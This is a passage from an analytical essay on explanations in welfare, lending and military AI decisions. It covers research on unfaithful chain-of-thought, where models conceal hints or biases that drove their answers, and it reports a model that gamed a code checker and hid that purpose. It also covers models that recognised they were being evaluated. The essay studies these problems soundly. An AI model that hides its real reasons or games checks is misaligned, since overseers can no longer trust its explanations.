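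Amsterdam tried an explainable boosting machine, called Smart Check, on real welfare applicants. It scored new applications and flagged those above 0.56 for investigation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. This type of model calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds them up, so people can graph each one. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The city promised in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, that the system would show which data had led to a flag. One employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate it and a third would make the final decision.

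A welfare office is unlikely to offer much better conditions for explaining a flag than these. The city gave several versions of the model to journalists, who built an imaginary applicant to see how the model would score her. The officials who handled Dutch childcare benefits had nothing comparable.

But the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the first version of Smart Check was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. To correct this, the developers changed how much weight each past case carried in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. They did the reverse for applications that had not. In tests, this removed most of the gap.

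In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the new version. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the aim was to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding the applications that deserved a closer look. It was now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city stopped the pilot that November.

The model's graphs could have shown an employee how much an extra address added to a score, but not why. The amount depended on about 3,400 past investigations, whose labels the city admitted were open to subjective interpretation, and on the decision to reweight those cases by nationality. Nationality was not one of the 15 inputs, so no graph would have shown it. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low, which no graph would have shown either. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas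 caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people.

The city found these problems by checking flagged applications and counting the mistakes for each group. It could have done the same with a model that nobody could read. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) propose using such error patterns to decide when an organisation must disclose more about its system. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, they also argue that useful disclosure is possible even for inscrutable models.

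After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers choose which applications to investigate. There is no graph of how caseworkers make that choice, and the city's analysis had found that they, too, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

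## Can a language model tell the reviewer why it made a recommendation?

A language model answers in ordinary sentences, so a reviewer who doubts its recommendation can ask for the reason. Suppose the benefits office replaces its scoring formula with a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. The model reads a claim file and recommends an investigation. The reviewer asks why, and the model replies that the claimant moved house, revised his income in the same month and sent payslips for only part of the year. That is much easier to use than a feature attribution of 0.45 for the move. She can check each fact, ask a follow-up question and read the answer to the claimant.

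When a reviewer asks a language model why it recommended an investigation, the reply may contain good grounds for one without giving the reason for the recommendation. To produce each word, the model passes the text so far through many layers of calculation and picks a likely next word. It answers the reviewer's question with a new series of these calculations. Developers train models to give answers that people find correct and helpful, and people can find an answer about payslips correct and helpful even if the claimant's surname changed the recommendation.

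### Reasons written before and after the recommendation

If the model gives its recommendation first and its reasons only when asked, the written reasons cannot have influenced the recommendation. They may still be accurate, but the reviewer would need other evidence to know that.

Many models now write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is more promising because the model uses the written working to calculate its answer. A model that cannot multiply two five-digit numbers in one step can write down partial results and add them up, and a reader can see where the total came from.

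But a model can also settle on an answer early and then produce an argument for it. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, call this rationalisation, following a distinction drawn by Scott Emmons and colleagues in 2025. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, cites two other studies as evidence that it is common. One used probes, which try to read a model's answer from its internal activity, and found that models often commit to an answer early and keep writing. The other found that the text had less and less influence on the answer once the chain of thought was 70 to 85 per cent complete.

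### Tests with planted hints

Researchers usually don't know the true reason for a model's answer, so they can't compare its chain of thought with that reason. To work around this, they ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a planted hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

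Miles Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023. Some of their hints were answers suggested by a supposed expert, and others were patterns in the position of the correct answer. The hints changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning did not mention the hints.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length before answering. They gave the models six kinds of hint, including a suggestion from the user, an answer in the data attached to the question, and an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it only 25 per cent of the time, and that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that did not acknowledge the hint tended to be longer, so a reviewer cannot assume that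 a detailed explanation is honest.

Young then gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 models that anyone can download. Over 41,832 runs, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of the answers that the hint had influenced, depending on the model. Across the models, the rate was lowest for hints that came from their own previous answers, at 35.5 per cent.

These figures concern the working, which a reviewer may never see. Several companies show users only a summary of it, and an office could easily build a system that displays only the final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young took 10,506 cases where the model had followed the hint and searched the working and the final answer separately for words connected with it.

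| Where words connected with the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the working and the final answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the working | 55.4% |
| Only in the final answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

In about two thirds of these cases, the final answer did not mention the hint. For GPT-OSS-120B, none of the 819 final answers mentioned it.

A word search is a crude test, however, because words such as "source" and "pattern" can turn up by coincidence, especially in working that runs to thousands of words. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the working contained "professor", "expert" or "authority" about 97 per cent of the time. But in *Lie to Me*, a language model that judged the full working found an acknowledgement of such hints in only 53.9 per cent of cases. Part of the gap may arise because the working can mention a professor without stating that the answer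 relies on the professor's opinion.

### Hints that take some working out

Emmons and colleagues argued that models are less able to reason unfaithfully when the reason they would hide requires a calculation. A model that can't do the calculation internally has to write it out, where a reviewer can read it.

Dhoot and colleagues tested this on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using difficult science questions that each model could usually answer correctly without help. A simple hint stated a wrong answer in a tag beside the question. A complex hint gave a formula, such as (D × V + X) mod 4, where A counts as 0, B as 1 and so on. This formula becomes (3 × 21 + 23) mod 4, which equals 2, or option C.

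With the simple hint, GPT-5.5 often chose the planted answer without mentioning the hint. It did this 38 percentage points more often than it chose that answer with no hint. With complex hints, the difference fell to 5 points. Most other models also came close to their no-hint rate, and when Claude Opus 4.8 followed a complex hint, its working nearly always showed the calculation.

Some of this evidence may be less encouraging than it looks. Outsiders see only a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning, which may have left out some mentions of the simple hint. A model might also ignore a complex hint because writing out the formula makes the trick obvious, rather than because it cannot solve the formula without writing it out. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

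The result is useful for monitoring long and difficult tasks, but it gives much less protection to a benefits claimant. The factor in the Dutch childcare model, "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", requires no calculation, so a language model could use it without writing anything down. It could use a surname or a postcode just as easily.

### When the influence comes from the case file

A caseworker's file normally contains letters, notes and forms rather than an answer key, and the model may retrieve them with a search tool. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested models in conditions closer to these. They gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with signs of what the user would like to hear. These signs appeared in the user's message or in a tool's output, as a plain summary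 of the user's views or as raw material such as an email chain.

The researchers then counted how often the reasoning behind answers that matched the user's preference contained an explicit decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 models, this rate was lower when signs of the preference came through a tool than when they came in the user's message, and lower for raw material than for a summary. The gap between the message and the tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

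Some answers would have matched the preference anyway. If a document retrieved by a tool influences a model less than a direct message does, a larger share of the matches will be coincidences, which could account for part of the gap. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a model will disclose the influence of an old caseworker's note as readily as that of a hint in the reviewer's question.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, studied decisions similar to those of a benefits office. They gave seven models invented or existing applications for loans, jobs and university places, and changed one characteristic at a time. Two of the loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. In its reasoning for the rejection, the applicant's debts were too high for his income. In its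 reasoning for the approval, his good credit outweighed the same debts. Religion was not mentioned as a factor in either case.

A single pair is weak evidence, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. There is stronger evidence from 2,500 applications, where the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 92 extra approvals. When the decision changed, only 12.4 per cent of the responses mentioned religion. In many other combinations of model and characteristic, the reasoning mentioned the characteristic often enough that Arcuschin and colleagues did not count it as a hidden influence.

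The lender could send the rejected applicant a sensible explanation. His debts may in fact have been high, so he could check the figures and find nothing wrong. He would learn that his religion played a role only if somebody ran his application again, preferably many times, without the sentence that indicated it. If the model rejected him in 18 of 20 runs with the sentence and 5 of 20 without it, the lender would know that the sentence mattered, regardless of the written reasoning.

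### Has faithfulness improved?

Newer models are not clearly better than older ones. A recent DeepSeek model had the highest rate in *Lie to Me*, at 89.9 per cent, whereas Chen and colleagues had measured 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 a year earlier. The two studies judged the reasoning differently, however, which may account for some of the gap. Young found that three methods of judging the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Many of the models that did better than GPT-5.5 on simple hints are also older.

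Training can make a model's explanations worse as well as better. Dhoot and colleagues followed one model, OLMo-3, through its training. After an early stage, its reasoning often reached the right answer, noted that the planted answer was different, and openly switched to it. In one case it chose the planted answer and added, "but I'm not sure why". After the next stage, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, it followed fewer hints. But when it did follow one, it more often argued for the planted answer, and the share of influenced answers that concealed the hint rose from 43 to 57 per cent. The study covers one family of models, so others may develop differently.

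Models also give unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that answered yes both to "Is X bigger than Y?" and to "Is Y bigger than X?", with a coherent argument each time. The rate was as high as 13 per cent for some commercial models but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned first. The same model acknowledged hints only 25 per cent of the time. These figures are compatible because the 0.04 per cent is the rate of one kind of contradiction on ordinary questions, while the 25 per cent covers only answers that a hint had changed. A reviewer therefore can't treat either figure as the chance that the explanation in front of her is false.

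OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes from two indirect measures that written reasoning will become harder to rely on as models become more capable. New designs may also move more of the reasoning out of the text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual step-by-step sequence.

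### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to study a model's calculation directly instead of relying on what the model writes about it. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published results from a method called circuit tracing. They made a copy of the model and replaced some of the copy's parts with components that are easier to understand. Each component tends to respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how these components affected one another and the output. They suppressed particular components in the original model to see whether its output changed as they had predicted from the graph.

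The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. The graph showed two calculations side by side. One estimated the total, somewhere in the low nineties, and the other used the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

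The school method is a good justification for 95, and a teacher could use it to check the answer, but the model didn't use it to reach that answer. The model had presumably learned to add in one way and, from the many explanations in its training text, to describe addition in another. We don't need to assume that it was trying to deceive anyone.

Circuit tracing is still far from usable for a benefits reviewer. Lindsey and colleagues said that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of expert work. A claim file may run to thousands of words. The graphs it produces also describe the simplified copy of the model and capture only part of the original model's calculation.

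More recent tools work faster and produce something closer to an explanation. A Substack post by akulakov describes an example from Anthropic's April 2026 report on its Claude Mythos Preview model. The model had added a useless variable to a program, apparently to satisfy an automatic checker, but its written reasoning did not mention this purpose. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into words described a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

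A reviewer would want this kind of discovery because it concerns one output and reveals something the reasoning left out. However, the tool's description is also generated text, and it could be plausible but wrong. Here the code did contain the useless variable, which supports the description. If the tool produced the description "distrusts the claimant's address" for a model, a reviewer would have no such confirmation unless she changed the address and ran the model again.

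Anthropic now applies such tools to large numbers of test conversations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools examines each conversation with Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge rates from 1 to 10 how strongly the model's internal activity shows a given state. A score of 6 or more means that the activity connects the state to a specific choice. Forty-three per cent of the conversations scored at least 6 for treating the situation as a test.

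In principle, somebody could test in the same way whether a model had treated a claimant's nationality as relevant. A high score would be a good reason to investigate further. A low score would be weaker evidence that the model had not treated nationality as relevant, because the tools may miss things and somebody has to decide in advance what to look for. The score would not show how much nationality had contributed compared with the house move. An office that pays to use a company's model over the internet normally has no access to the model's internal activity, so it would have to ask the supplier to run the test.

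### Written justifications for military strikes

The difference between a justification and a reason matters most when the decision is to kill someone. Air Force Times reports that Claude, as part of the American military's Maven system, ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. The article gives no source for this and quotes none of the drafts.

The claim about ranking also appears in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), which reports that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Klare does not mention legal justifications. Both accounts may depend on the same earlier reporting, so the claim about ranking is only somewhat better supported than the claim about drafting legal justifications. Neither account shows that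 Claude ranked the school in Minab as a target or justified striking it. Klare adds that the government has since barred Anthropic from supplying the military and has recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to replace it.

Suppose the reports are right, and the system ranks a coastal radar station third out of 1,000 targets. It then drafts a paragraph explaining that the station guides air defence missiles, that destroying it would help aircraft cross the coast, and that the nearest homes are 800 metres away. A military lawyer checks these claims against recent pictures and other intelligence and finds them all true. The paragraph gives valid grounds for the strike, which may be enough for the lawyer's task.

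But there may be 40 other radar stations on the list, and much the same paragraph would fit most of them, so it does not explain why this one ranked third and another 600th. The station may have appeared in more intelligence reports than the others, or near the beginning of the material given to the model. A commander may have asked for coastal targets first. The lawyer cannot tell from the draft whether any of these affected the ranking, because the draft is meant to show that the strike is lawful, and all 41 strikes may be lawful.

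If the military has enough missiles for only the first 200 targets, the ranking still determines which places it attacks that day, and perhaps which ones analysts have time to check properly. If the model itself judged strategic importance instead of sorting targets by written criteria, an officer could ask it to explain its judgment, but would have the same reasons to doubt the answer as to doubt its account of adding 36 and 59.

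A drafted justification can also repeat a mistake in the data, like the outdated label on the school in Minab. Asking a model to justify a strike that the system has already recommended carries a further danger, because the model may be able to produce a legal case for almost any building. Claude Sonnet 4 produced reasonable arguments both for and against a loan from the same financial details. The military could test this by giving the system sites that its lawyers have already ruled out and counting how many convincing justifications it produces. If it produces them for most of the sites, a lawyer learns very little from a well-written draft about whether a strike is lawful.

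## What do experiments show about how reviewers use and give reasons?

Experiments have often found that explanations make people more willing to accept advice, including bad advice. So if the benefits reviewer now gets an explanation with every flag, either from software such as SHAP or from a language model, she may become more willing to accept bad recommendations. Her managers hope she will notice when an explanation makes no sense and reject the recommendation.

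### Explanations and the system's errors

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people online. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, and others answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers picked examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people (84 per cent on the reviews and 65 per cent on the logic questions), so that people and the AI could correct each other's mistakes.

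One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, they saw highlighted words or phrases, chosen by either LIME or a researcher. For the logic questions, they saw a short written argument.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time. With the AI's recommendation and confidence figure, they were right 89 per cent of the time, better than either people or the AI alone. When LIME's explanation of the recommended answer was added, they were right 88 per cent of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either, and the researcher's highlights helped no more than LIME's.

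On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The averages don't show this change because the two effects can cancel out. Suppose the benefits reviewer gets 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. Without explanations, she accepts 72 of the right ones and rejects 12 of the wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 76 of the right ones and rejects 8 of the wrong ones. She makes 84 correct decisions either way, but with explanations she accepts 12 of the system's errors instead of 8.

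Bansal and colleagues point out that in earlier studies that had seemed more favourable to explanations, the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. Anything that persuades people to agree with such a system will make them more accurate, even if they never catch its mistakes.

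### Risk scores in bail and loan decisions

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested a task closer to what an official does. They showed 554 online participants profiles of real American defendants whom courts had released before trial. Participants estimated how likely each defendant was to be arrested again or miss a court date. Some also saw a model's risk score. The accuracy measure runs from 0 to 1. A false alarm is a prediction that a defendant would be arrested again or miss a court date when the defendant did neither.

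| | Participants alone | Participants who saw the score | The score by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False alarm rate | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

The score improved participants' predictions, but they would have done better still by copying it. Their opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on the cases they saw, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse they did.

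The score influenced predictions about black defendants 26 per cent more strongly than predictions about white defendants when it was higher than the average estimate of people who had not seen it. Part of the difference came from participants giving extra weight to previous convictions, which the model had already counted. The benefits reviewer might count the house move twice in the same way.

Green and Chen tested explanations in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, with 1,156 participants who assessed defendants and 732 who assessed loan applicants. In each setting, one group saw a list of the facts that had noticeably raised or lowered the score. Their predictions were no more accurate than those of people who saw only the score, even though the list should have helped them avoid double counting by showing which facts the model used. In the loans setting,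 people with explanations relied more on the score when it was more accurate, but in the bail setting they relied on it less when it was more accurate.

These participants were members of the public. Trained officials may do better, but training does not remove automation bias. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. Experience helped a good deal, but wrong suggestions still led even the very experienced radiologists to misrate many mammograms they would probably have rated correctly on their own.

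### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring systems. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

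Whether people or the AI were better at the task alone mattered much more. When people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. People identified birds with 81 per cent accuracy alone and 90 per cent with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with only 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone.

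The suggested reason is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. If so, a caseworker who could decide a claim well without the software has a reasonable chance of catching its mistakes, while one who could not is unlikely to learn to catch them from an explanation.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) automated their earlier method, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI, which includes language models. The results were similar to their earlier ones. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but in the 54 experiments that also tested AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 below the better of people alone and AI alone.

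This time, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone. That is encouraging for offices that want better decisions on average, but it does not show that reviewers catch more errors. If the AI is better than the person, an explanation can produce the gain just by getting her to agree more often, as in the hotel review study. The finding is also exploratory, because the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

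### When an explanation makes checking easier

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed in 2023 that explanations can reduce over-reliance on an AI if they save people effort in checking its answers. Participants looked for the correct exit from a maze with an AI's help. In a hard maze, they could check a bare recommendation only by solving the maze themselves, and they often accepted wrong answers. When the AI also drew its route, they could see whether the line went through a wall, and they accepted fewer wrong answers. In an easy maze, where people could find the exit quickly themselves, the drawn route made little difference.

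For the benefits reviewer, the equivalent of the drawn route is a statement such as "the payslips for March and April are missing", which she can check in the file in a minute. She can't check a feature attribution of 0.45 for the house move this way, because no document in the file could show whether the right figure was 0.45 or 0.20.

In a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. People can follow a link to a source, and they can notice a contradiction without knowing the answer.

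The book-review results in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues fit this account fairly well. Explaining the recommended answer improved accuracy on that task by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. People working alone would have spotted most of the AI's mistakes there. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious errors and learned to distrust it, although they accept that other differences between the tasks may have contributed.

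People under time pressure look for quick checks. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use AI agents to write software, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers found the agents' code hard to review and settled for "efficient, not perfect, oversight". One shortcut was to treat passing the automated tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This is sensible if the tests are thorough, but broken code can still pass.

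All these checks test the AI's answer. A route that avoids every wall leads to the right exit, however the AI found it. So the explanations that help reviewers most point them to grounds for the decision, and reviewers can use them well without learning why the AI produced the output.

### Do people know what influenced them?

After deciding, the reviewer may have to write down why. She will usually be sincere, but psychologists have known for decades that people can be sincere and still be wrong about why they made a decision.

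The best-known evidence comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied it had mattered.

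Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often work out their reasons as an outsider would, by asking what would plausibly lead someone to that choice. A study they describe, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, supports this and is closer to a reviewer's work. Students read a file about a job applicant in which the researchers had varied several facts, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during an interview. The students then rated her and said how much each fact had affected their ratings. They were accurate about what had affected their ratings of her intelligence, but not their other ratings. For every rating, their answers closely matched the guesses of people who had never seen the file.

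In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed participants the chosen photograph and asked them to explain the choice, but in three of the 15 rounds they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People noticed the swap immediately only 13 per cent of the time. Including people who later said they had suspected something, the researchers put detection at no more than 26 per cent. When people didn't notice the swap, they explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

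The researchers called this choice blindness, and it can also affect opinions that people care about more. In a 2012 experiment by Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg, 160 people rated statements on moral questions in a survey, and the researchers then secretly reversed some of the statements. When the participants discussed their answers, 53 per cent argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once.

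Critics dispute how much these experiments prove. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that position may have influenced the stocking choices only indirectly. A shopper who examines the pairs from left to right, and slightly prefers the one she has just examined when she sees no difference, will tend to choose the last pair. If she says it seemed better made, she is reporting what she was thinking at the time. The photograph experiment shows that people can invent a reason without noticing, but not how often they do so when nobody has tricked them.

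Better questioning also helps. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment in 2013, but for some choices a trained interviewer first helped participants recall in detail how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps. They seem to have had access to much more of the process than they would normally have reported.

### From stockings to case files

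A benefits reviewer is better placed to give a sound reason for her decision than someone choosing between identical stockings, because she has rules to apply and documents to consult. If she writes that two payslips are missing, anyone can check. That reason may justify her decision even if it is not why she made it.

But the conditions that produced wrong explanations in the experiments are also present here. The reviewer sees the recommendation before she has formed a view, and a claim file nearly always contains something that would justify a closer look. If she would have cleared the claim without the score of 0.90, the score was a cause of her decision. She may still write only that the claimant's income estimate had changed, and believe that this was her reason.

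Green and Chen's experiments come closest to testing this. Green and Chen asked 554 people how much the risk score had influenced them and compared the answers with the score's measured influence. Participants could generally tell how strongly it had affected them, which is a better result than the stocking experiment would suggest. Asking reviewers how much they rely on a system is therefore worthwhile.

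Reviewers may be less aware of how they use a score. In one group of the larger bail experiment, participants who saw a score above the usual estimate moved about halfway towards it for black defendants, but only 12 per cent of the way for white ones. Across that experiment, 4.4 per cent of participants reported that they had considered race. Some may have been unwilling to admit it, and others may have reacted to facts that differed between black and white defendants, such as the number of previous arrests. Either way, a defendant could not have learned from their accounts why the score counted for more in his case.

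Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, found with 2,140 online participants that a score can also change how much risk a person will accept. Two people might agree that a defendant has a 30 per cent chance of missing his trial but disagree about whether to release him, so they separated each participant's estimate of the risk from the decision based on it.

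Seeing a score made people's risk estimates more accurate, but it also changed what they decided at a given level of perceived risk. In the bail setting, participants became more sensitive to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 per cent. When deciding on government loans for home improvements, they became more cautious at every level of risk and gave out 8.3 per cent less aid. If an official refused a loan and wrote "high risk of default", her reason would be true but would leave out that seeing the score had made her stricter.

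None of these experiments compared the written reasons in a case file with what had changed the decision. An agency could make this comparison by giving the same file to 200 caseworkers, telling half of them that the score was 0.90 and the other half that it was 0.20. Suppose 70 caseworkers in the first group and 40 in the second opened an investigation. The higher score would account for about 30 of the investigations. If all 110 caseworkers wrote that they were investigating because of the revised income, roughly 30 of them would have left out the score even though it changed their decision, but the agency could not tell which 30.

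### Is it a double standard to ask more of machines?

If people are this unreliable about their own reasons, it may seem unfair to demand better from software. John Zerilli and colleagues make this objection in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). When we ask an official to explain a decision, we expect her to describe her aims, her beliefs and the evidence she considered, not what happened in her brain. They argue that we should accept explanations at a similar level from machines, and that critics who insist on seeing a model's inner workings hold it to a standard no person could meet.

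This does little to help an organisation that uses human review to answer concerns about opacity, though it has some force as a point about fairness to machines. If people are as opaque as software, adding a person to an opaque system gives us two opaque decision-makers. The organisation needs to show that the person contributes something the software lacks.

A tribunal can cross-examine the benefits reviewer about which documents she read, how long she spent on them and whether she has cleared other claimants with the same pattern. These questions would quickly expose a reviewer who had approved the flag without opening the file. They are less reliable for finding out what influenced a reviewer who did open it, since the people who chose the stockings also answered direct questions sincerely and wrongly. A model can be easier to test in this respect, because an investigator can rerun it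 without the house move, whereas the reviewer cannot decide the claim again as though she had never seen it.

People can commit themselves to the reasons they give. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports, so whoever gives it also makes a commitment about later cases. If a reviewer writes that she is stopping a payment because the claimant left out two months of earnings, the next claimant who leaves out two months can expect the same treatment. If she treats him differently, he can ask her why. The reason guides and limits her later decisions, even if her first decision had more to do with a bad mood.

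This seems to me the strongest reply to Zerilli and colleagues, but it depends on what the reviewer writes. If she writes only "The system gave a score of 0.90", she commits herself to nothing except following the system. A language model's explanation is weaker still, because the model may give a different answer to the next similar claim, as Claude Sonnet 4 did with two nearly identical loan applications. The office could adopt the model's stated reason as a rule and test whether the model's later recommendations follow it, but then the office would be making the commitment.

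*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that AI may eventually be easier to inspect than human experts. When an examiner refuses a disability claim, nobody can verify that her stated reasons were the real ones, and she may not know herself. In Caputo's view, administrative law requires records and written reasons as a substitute for this knowledge, and skilled officials learn to write reasons that survive review. Researchers can at least examine a model's internal activity directly. If their methods become reliable, a court might be able to confirm that a model relied only on facts the law allows.

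Caputo cites Nisbett and Wilson for the claim that people normally rationalise their judgements after the fact, but their experiments don't establish that this is the norm. He is more cautious about AI. He says current techniques give limited insight into large models, and the results of circuit tracing support this.

The direction he describes is plausible, because researchers can copy a model, rerun it and alter its parts, and they can't do any of this to a caseworker. But better tools for inspecting the model would explain only its recommendation. If a reviewer approves it, a claimant who wants to know why the reviewer agreed would still have to rely on what the reviewer says.

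## What must a reviewer be able to explain under data protection and AI law?

European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. But human review and explanation are separate duties, and an office that adds a reviewer may have to explain less than before.

### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such decisions only if it needs them for a contract with the person, legislation authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Legislation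 that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

Public bodies will usually need that legislation. The law professor Williams points out in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* that people, such as benefits claimants who need the money, can rarely consent freely to what a public authority wants from them.

The right to an explanation comes mainly from Article 15. Paragraph 1(h) lets a person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. It refers to decisions under Article 22 and adds "at least in those cases", and lawyers disagree about whether it covers other decisions.

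Suppose the benefits office stops payments whenever a claim scores above 0.80, and nobody looks at the file. A claimant whose claim scored 0.90 can ask how the system reached that score. If a reviewer reads the file before stopping the payment herself, the decision is no longer based solely on automated processing. The claimant then loses the right to ask how the score was reached, if Article 15(1)(h) covers only Article 22 decisions. He can still ask for a copy of his data, which should include the score, but he would learn very little from the number alone.

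Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities are meant to prevent sham reviews. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and her involvement must be more than symbolic. But a conscientious reviewer who checks every payslip meets this standard without knowing why the claim scored 0.90, so the claimant can lose the explanation even if nobody is trying to evade the law.

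This arrangement can be defended, because Article 22 protects people from decisions made solely by a machine, and a real reviewer is someone a claimant can persuade and who can give reasons. It works less well if the claimant objects that the system should never have selected them.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. But EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the member states' first compromise text omits this change. The existing article applies unless the European Parliament and the member states agree to replace it.

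### SCHUFA and scores that others rely on

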